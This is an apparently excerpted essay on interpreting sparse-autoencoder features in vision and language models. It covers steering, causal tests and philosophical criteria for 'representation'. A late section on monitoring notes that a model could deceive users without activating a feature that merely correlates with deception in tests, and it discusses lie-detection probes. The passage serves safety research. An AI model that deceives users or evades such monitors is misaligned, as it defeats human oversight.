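| Floor, pills, face | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |

The second order starts with the patch where the feature is most active, and it does worse. In the real tests, CaFE's order restored the feature's activity faster than an order based on how active the feature was at each patch. CaFE's order helped slightly even for features whose activity is in the expected place.

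Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Mismatches between the active patches and the causes were rare in early layers and reached about 14% in layer 22. With only 100 features, the true share in that layer could be from about 8% to 22%, and the judgments were subjective. Still, labeling features by their most active patches will sometimes describe something other than the cause, such as the floor instead of the pills.

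The insertion test shares a weakness with activation patching. A few patches on a blank background are an unusual input, and the feature may respond differently to them than to a complete photograph. The test also doesn't measure how "Despair" affects CLIP's output.

### What does the feature cause?

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured how precisely changes to single features affect CLIP's output. By its criteria, only 10% to 15% of neurons and SAE features are steerable, but SAEs provide thousands more steerable features than the model has steerable neurons. Suppressing selected features also made CLIP harder to fool with misleading words written on an image.

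Better performance after steering doesn't always support a claim about features, though. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, amplified all the SAE features that were active on an image and raised CLIP's accuracy on one set of photographs from 63.96% to 68.08%, their largest gain with this method. They show that the change amounts to:

h′ = h + α(h − b) + αe

Here b is close to the average activation, and e is the SAE's reconstruction error. If the SAE were perfect, e would be zero and the individual features would drop out of the formula. Steering would then move each image further from the average, which doesn't require an SAE. The gain is therefore weak evidence that any particular feature controls the classification.

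A second version amplified features selectively, using similar images and their correct labels, and reached 85.40%. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that useful features exist but are hard to select, since the features that matter for rebuilding an activation may not matter for the task. But steering CLIP's activations without an SAE, using the same images and labels, reached 84.12%, so the SAE features added little. The two methods were also close, at 79.14% and 78.97%, when CLIP predicted the labels itself.

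*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) tests what a single feature does in models that combine a vision network with a language model. The researchers gave each model a plain white image, added one feature's direction to every patch in the vision network, and asked the language model to describe the image. This method describes the feature by its effect, unlike automatic labeling from examples.

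For one feature, the photographs that activated it most led to a description of a bird on a branch, while steering led to a description of branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features on which the two methods differed most by one measure. In Gemma 3, the description from photographs named an animal for 125 features where the description from steering named background. When the researchers hid the inactive parts of the photographs instead of highlighting the active ones, the number fell to 23. Much of the confusion can therefore be avoided without steering.

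To score a description, they had an image generator produce images from it and checked whether those images activated the feature more than random photographs did. On 1,000 features, the AUROC was 0.691 for steering, 0.740 for photographs with the inactive parts hidden, and 0.806 for both together. Steering with random directions of the same size scored 0.439, so the descriptions depend on the feature and not just on disturbing the model.

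However, this score measures whether the description fits what activates the feature. A steering description could score badly because it is wrong, or because the feature's effects differ from what activates it, as with the "primary" feature that made a language model write "school". The language model can also describe things that aren't in the image. Without steering, the largest Gemma model described the white image as a bird in flight, whereas two smaller ones correctly described a blank space. A researcher who steers a feature and gets a description of a bird should first check the model's description of the unsteered image.

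### From patches to the whole image

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) change a feature in a vision network and pass the resulting activations to a decoder, a second network that turns them back into an image. The photographs that most activated one feature showed birds with pale tails, but the feature might also have stood for the tail's position or for flight. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter in the decoded image.

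To test whether such drawings help, Gu and colleagues had a language model guess which of two similar photographs activates a feature more. On bird photographs, the model guessed correctly 66.3% of the time when given only the most active examples. Adding the least active examples raised this to 73.0%, and adding the drawings as well raised it to 74.8%. The drawings improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, but by less than two percentage points each time.

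They also studied features of the global token, which collects information from all patches and is more closely tied to the network's predictions. The decoder can't draw this token, so they looked for patch features that influence it. Each patch feature gets a score:

score = sum over patches of |activity × sensitivity|

Sensitivity is how much the global feature would respond to a small push along the patch feature's direction. A patch feature with an activity of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.2 adds 2 to the score, and an inactive one adds nothing, however sensitive the global feature is to it. When Gu and colleagues selected the top 128 features by sensitivity alone, 96% of them were inactive in the relevant part of the image.

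They then combined the directions of the top features and steered with them. As a comparison, they pushed the patches directly along the gradient, the direction in which the global feature increases fastest. They measured the change in the global feature twice, first inside the network and then after drawing the image and feeding it back in:

| Strength | Direction | Change inside the network | Change after redrawing |
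|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gradient | 180.9 | 28.7 |
| 0.01 | 256 patch features | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| 0.03 | Gradient | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| 0.03 | 256 patch features | 99.8 | 33.9 |

Measured inside the network, the gradient looks far better at both strengths. But at the higher strength, the drawn image collapses, and the feature is less active when the network processes that image. Here too, which method works depends on the outcome measure.

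After redrawing, steering moved global features in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases, compared with 64.4% for single patch features. Steering along an unrelated direction would do so about half the time. Feature activity rose consistently with steering strength in 73.9% of cases for global features and 63.1% for single patch features. Gu and colleagues attribute the global features' better results to combining many patch features. This is plausible, but the two tests also used different SAEs, layers and ways of setting the strength. The decoder may also have caused some of the failures.

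As a control, they steered with randomly chosen active patch features and found that the top-ranked features changed the global feature about 33 times as much. The top-ranked features were more active, so steering with them also changed the activations more. Relative to the size of that change, their effect on the global feature was about ten times that of the random features.

The combined direction includes features that aren't specific to the target. The same patch feature ranked first for three different global features of bird photographs, and it is mostly active on the background and changes nearly the whole image. The decoder is also separate from the network that makes predictions. A whiter tail in the drawing shows how the decoder renders the direction, but a classifier that uses the same activations might not respond to that direction.

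### Easy edits, difficult judgments

Images make the first causal question easier to test because researchers can edit the input directly. They can cover a tail, move it or brighten it by degrees while leaving every other pixel unchanged. They can then measure how much the feature responds, not just whether it is on or off. These edits can also introduce unintended changes, such as the edges of a square patch used to cover the tail.

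It is harder to judge whether steering changed only the named concept. When Bau and colleagues removed trees, walls appeared in their place. Something has to fill the space, so even a perfectly specific change must add something other than a tree. Researchers need to decide beforehand which changes follow from removing a tree and which count as side effects.

Counting changed pixels doesn't settle this, because it shows how much changed but not what changed. Automatic judges also have limits. The outlines drawn by the segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used had an average overlap of only 23.4% with the correct outlines of objects. Gu and colleagues found that CLIP's ratings of how well descriptions match images stayed between 0.202 and 0.204, even when better descriptions raised the share of correct guesses from 62.9% to 67.3%.

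For the tail feature, a researcher could brighten the tail in some photographs and change only its position in others. If only brightening raises the feature's activity, brightness activates it. The researcher could then turn the feature up in a bird classifier and check whether this shifts the classifier's answers towards white-tailed species more than random directions of the same size do. If the answers shift just as much towards white-headed species, the feature probably stands for white plumage in general, and "white tail" is too narrow a name.

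## Must a feature control behavior in order to represent?

The hotel feature tracks how cheerful a review is, but turning it up doesn't make the model write a more cheerful one. Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the feature represents positive sentiment, because they mean different things by "represent". In machine learning, people often call any activation inside a network a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science usually reserve the word for internal states that stand in for something and help explain what the system does.

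### From information to use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "represent" into three levels. At level 1, a state represents any concept it carries information about. If half of the reviews are cheerful and the hotel feature's activity always reveals which ones, the feature carries 1 bit of information about sentiment and therefore represents sentiment at this level.

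In Millière and Buckner's example, block letters are thrown into a pond. The pond also meets this standard, because its ripples depend on the letters. Anyone who finds it absurd that a pond represents a word needs a standard that requires more than carrying information. Level 1 also leaves open what a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex may respond to an edge in an image, but the edge is often also the boundary of an object and part of a texture, so the cell's activity carries information about all three.

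At level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or come in a format that the rest of the system could use. The retina's output contains the information that a person is looking at a cat, but the brain needs many more steps to extract it. Researchers often test for a usable format with a linear probe, assuming that a later layer could do what such a simple decoder does. The hotel feature passes this test, but the pond doesn't reach level 2 because it has no goals and no later stage that could use the ripples.

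At level 3, the system must use the state. Neuroscientists say a brain area called MT represents the direction of motion partly because stimulating it changes a monkey's judgments about which way dots are moving. Baker and colleagues don't regard the higher levels as more correct. Level 2 can explain how a system might perform a task, and level 3 can explain how the system actually performs it.

The choice of level affects how many representations researchers find. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the parts of a language model that store the meaning of a phrase. Swapping activations between inputs showed that only a few locations stored it in a way that affected the answer, while probes picked out far more locations.

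### What counts as using information?

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines three conditions that many philosophers accept. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

1. it carries information about the property;
2. the system uses that information to perform a task;
3. it could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the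 network cannot add once it is removed. Freiesleben means representation in the sense that m represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, not mental representation. Ronge and colleagues adopted these conditions as a working hypothesis for their study of coffee features.

If removing information from a model changes its output, that does not always show the model was using the information. Harding requires the output to get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model has to continue "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about whether the subject is singular changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the intervention has changed the tense and provides no evidence that the model was using the information about number.

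The effect we should expect from a feature depends on what it is supposed to represent. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) limits its account to states that are supposed to fit the world, such as beliefs, and leaves out states that the world is supposed to fit, such as goals. The label "positive sentiment" could describe either kind. If the hotel feature records that the review so far is cheerful, the model would naturally use it to answer questions such as "Did the guest enjoy the stay?" If the feature sets the tone of what comes next, turning it up should make the model write cheerfully.

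The steering experiment tested only whether the feature makes the model write cheerful reviews. To test whether the model uses the feature to record the sentiment of a review it reads, a researcher could give it an angry review, turn the feature up and ask whether the guest was happy. If the answer changes to "yes", the model does use the feature this way, even though the feature doesn't make it write cheerful reviews. The "primary" feature, which made the model write "school", may be a real example.

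A state can also be in use without any visible effect on behavior. Baker and colleagues give the example of neurons that hold something in working memory that the person ends up not needing. The memory system used the information, but the person's actions would not show it. Use is therefore a weaker requirement than control over behavior.

Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, meets the stronger requirement. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board, but probes could read from its activations whether a square was black, white or empty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers whether the probes had found information that the model did not use. When researchers edited the representation of the board in the activations, however, the model's output changed as expected, so the model apparently uses this information to choose moves.

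### Content from causal role

The way a system uses a state may help determine what the state represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain this with a puzzle about whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the first pair is a square and a circle and the second is two smiling faces, the answer is "no", because the shapes differ and the faces match.

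A simple algorithm for the puzzle has two intermediate variables. One is 1 if the shapes match, and the other is 1 if the faces match. The algorithm answers "yes" if the two variables are equal. In the example, the shape variable is 0 and the face variable is 1, so the answer is "no". If a researcher sets the face variable to 0, the answer changes to "yes", which would be correct if the faces were different. The variable represents whether the faces match because it depends on the faces and affects the answer in this way.

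Geiger and colleagues suggest that if a neural network implements the algorithm, the part of the network corresponding to the face variable inherits that variable's content. They assume that the inputs and outputs already mean something. Their account also has a problem that comes from causal abstraction. If researchers may match network and algorithm in arbitrarily complicated ways, almost any algorithm fits, and the network would then represent almost anything. Whether a claim about content is credible therefore depends on how well the limits on the matching are justified.

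### When steering fails

Someone who accepts a use-based view might conclude from a failed steering experiment that the feature doesn't represent its concept. But the model may use the feature even though the researcher steered it badly:

- The place may be wrong. Jacopin's change to rhyme features worked only at the last token of the prompt.
- The strength may be wrong. Many of the features that Khan and colleagues tested changed refusals only above a certain strength.
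- The direction may be wrong. Sadeghi and Becker's best detectors of truthfulness steered worse than the mean difference.
- Another feature may do the same work, so that suppressing one of them changes nothing.

Harding adds that a model may read the same property from an activation in several ways, so an intervention that changes one probe's prediction may leave the information intact for later layers. Harding therefore proposes training several good probes and checking that the intervention makes all their predictions less certain. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 99%, the uncertainty should rise from 0.08 bits towards 1 bit.

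How much a failure tells us depends on how often the method would have worked if the model did use the feature. Suppose a researcher thinks at first that the chance of this is 50%. The table shows how a result should change that estimate for three made-up methods:

| Method | Works if the model uses the feature | Works if it doesn't | Chance of use after success | Chance of use after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
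| Untuned steering | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| Well-tuned steering | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Very strong push | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Failed steering is weak evidence against an interpretability claim unless the steering was well tuned, in which case it comes closer to a refutation. Researchers can check their method by trying it on a direction that is known to work, as Liu did with refusal before reporting that steering against "overthinking" failed. Success on the known direction rules out broken code, but some features may be harder to steer than refusal.

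### When steering works

The very strong push in the table often works even if the model doesn't normally use the feature. Suppose the hotel feature's activity ranges from 0 to 5 on ordinary text, and the model writes cheerful reviews only when a researcher raises it to 50. The model may not use the feature when it writes cheerful reviews on its own. The researcher has shown that the feature can control behavior, but not that the model normally uses it to do so, as with a patch that uses a dormant pathway.

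Millière and Buckner therefore ask for changes in behavior that fit the proposed content and that mere disturbance can't explain. To show that the model normally uses the feature, a researcher should stay within the range of values that ordinary texts produce, and also remove the feature where it is active without intervention. For the hotel feature, the researcher would take a cheerful review, check that the model answers questions about it correctly, and then lower the feature to its usual value on angry reviews. If the model now answers that the guest was unhappy, but still correctly answers where the hotel is and how long the guest stayed, it probably uses the feature for sentiment.

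The last part of the test matters because one activation carries information about many properties. Harding imagines an intervention that is meant to remove information about singular and plural, but also disrupts the model's analysis of the sentence. The model then gets the verb wrong, as predicted, but because of that disruption. Probes for other properties can reveal such damage if their predictions change more than they do after a random change of the same size. Nobody can probe for every property, so Harding regards the evidence as a matter of degree.

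### What would misrepresentation look like?

Many philosophers think that a representation must be able to be wrong. The ripples in the pond can't misrepresent the letters, because even an unusual shape is just what those letters produced in that wind. Harding turns this requirement into an experiment.

In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that an activation misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher changes the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, while their predictions about other properties stay the same. If BERT's confidence that the sentence is grammatical then increases, the result supports the explanation.

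*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers used a probe's errors to adjust a language model's activations. The adjustment made little difference to how well the model predicted text in general, but it improved the model's results on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) counts such improvements as evidence that a model had misrepresented something.

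An improvement can also come from supplying missing information. If the probe's prediction for "waltzes" was 50% noun and 50% verb, the activation was uninformative, and the researcher has in effect given the model a hint. If the probe gave verb a 95% probability, "misrepresentation" is a better description. Researchers should therefore report what the probe predicted before the correction.

The state may also be correct while the system misuses it. Suppose the hotel feature is highly active on the sarcastic sentence "Wonderful, another night without hot water", and the model answers that the guest was happy. The feature may misrepresent the guest's mood, or it may correctly represent that the text contains a positive word, and the model may be wrong to rely on that. Baker and colleagues describe a similar choice for a brain area that responds to faces and sometimes to electrical outlets.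 The area either misrepresents outlets as faces or correctly represents "a face or something like one". They choose between these readings by asking what task the area serves.

This difficulty remains under causal abstraction. A network might solve the puzzle about pairs except that it treats two particular faces as matching when they don't match. Geiger and colleagues point out that a more complicated algorithm that includes this exception describes the network perfectly. Under that description, the network makes no internal error. To say that it misrepresents the faces, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm, for instance because it predicts behavior on new inputs better or because the wider system treats the exception as a mistake.

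Yetman rejects the requirement altogether. A map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly is enough for a driver who uses only highways. Someone who holds a perfect map upside down will keep getting lost. Accuracy alone therefore explains neither success nor failure. This is a good argument against equating misrepresentation with failure at a task, but it doesn't refute Harding's condition. That condition requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and the faulty map clearly meets it. Harding also accepts that a misrepresentation doesn't always make the output worse.

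Yetman's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time. A map of Toronto should help its owner get from any point in the city to any other. By the same reasoning, a feature that represents sentiment should help the model answer questions about a review, summarize it and guess its star rating. Yetman offers four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: a state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behavior. Yetman doesn't claim they are all necessary, so a feature that fails to meet them might still represent.

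### Does a monitor need any of this?

Many people who work with features don't need to settle what representation is. A hotel company can use a feature to find angry reviews whether or not the model itself uses that feature, and this is enough for the pragmatic interpretability that Joshi and colleagues discuss. Williams and colleagues defend a related view about how to divide a network into parts. They doubt that there is one true division, and would judge each division by how well it helps people understand, predict or change the network for a given purpose.

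Baker and colleagues mention devices that let people move a robotic arm by brain activity. Research on macaques suggests that, for the most part, the animals can control such a device only with patterns of activity that are already well established, presumably because their brains use them. Whether the brain uses a signal may therefore matter even for these devices, which in principle need only signals they can decode.

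The main objection to relying on reading alone is that the signal may be a correlate that disappears under new conditions. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine a study of how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If the ripe apples are red and the others green, a response to color looks like a response to ripeness. Suppose half of the apples are ripe and color matches ripeness perfectly:

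I(ripeness; response) = 1 bit

I(ripeness; response | color) = 0 bits

The first line is the information the response carries about ripeness, and the second is how much of that information remains once we know the color. On a variety that stays green when ripe, a monitor based on this response would classify every apple as unripe and be right only half the time.

A steering experiment might not have revealed the problem. If the person chooses apples by color, changing the response will change which apples they eat. The brain uses the response, and a researcher can control behavior with it, but it still doesn't reliably indicate ripeness. The researcher can find this out by varying color and ripeness separately. Similarly, the hotel company should test its monitor on sarcastic reviews and on angry ones written in polite language.

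Causal evidence is more valuable when the monitor is supposed to predict what the model will do. A feature may be active whenever a model deceives users in tests, but if the deception doesn't depend on it, the model could later deceive them without activating it. It would be safer to monitor a feature that the model needs in order to deceive. To find one, researchers have to remove features and see whether the deception stops. Turning a feature up shows that it can cause deception, but the model may still be able to deceive without it.

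Lie detection researchers have debated this question. According to Williams and colleagues, early studies trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and one study described this as extracting a model's "internal belief". The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalized poorly, and argued that a state is a belief only if it drives behavior that suits its content. In response, later researchers tested whether probes generalized to new sets of statements, and used interventions to test whether models used the information the probes detected.

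Ronge and colleagues draw a different pragmatic conclusion from their experiments with coffee features. They argue that people concerned with safety should ask less what a feature represents and more what happens when someone changes it, and how predictable the effects are. They compare this to drug approval, where regulators don't demand a full account of how a drug works but do want trials on diverse groups of patients and a record of side effects. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a quick estimate of a feature's influence on the output predicts the effect of ablating it much better than the feature's activity does.

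This is good advice for anyone who wants to steer a model, but it is less useful for monitoring, which depends on the relation between the input and the feature. Ronge and colleagues want to make that relation less central. The comparison with drugs also shows how much testing the pragmatic approach requires, since doctors who don't understand how a drug works can't easily predict its effect on a new group of patients.

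### Matching the claim to the evidence

Researchers can avoid much of the disagreement by choosing a verb that fits their evidence. The table gives a minimum for four common claims, using "represents" in the sense that requires use:

| Claim about a feature | Least evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It detects positive sentiment | It reads sentiment correctly on new texts, including texts where sentiment and its usual correlates come apart | Whether the model uses it |
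| It influences how cheerful the text is | Changing it changes cheerfulness on a stated range of prompts, by more than random directions of the same size do | What it stands for, and whether it has this effect in normal operation |
| It represents positive sentiment | It detects sentiment, and changing it within its normal range affects later processing as that content predicts, while likely confounders stay constant | Whether other parts represent sentiment too |
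| It is the mechanism for cheerful text | Researchers have traced the steps from input to output, blocking them stops the behavior, restoring them brings it back, and tests for backup routes find none | Whether the same steps operate under untested conditions |

Evidence for the claim in one row doesn't always support the claims in earlier rows. The "hair" feature that Arad and colleagues found, for example, influences text about hair without detecting the word, so it supports the second claim but not the first. A single feature will rarely support the last claim. A mechanism, as Millière and Buckner describe it, consists of parts, their interactions and their organization, so one direction can be at most a component.

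The evidence needed within a row depends on how people want to use the claim, as Harding says of representation. Researchers who use "represents" only in the sense of level 1 can support the claim with a probe alone, but they should state that they mean level 1, because many readers will assume that the model uses the feature. It is accurate to say that the hotel feature "detects positive sentiment in hotel reviews", but "represents positive sentiment" would need the experiment in which a researcher changes the feature while the model answers questions about the guest's mood.
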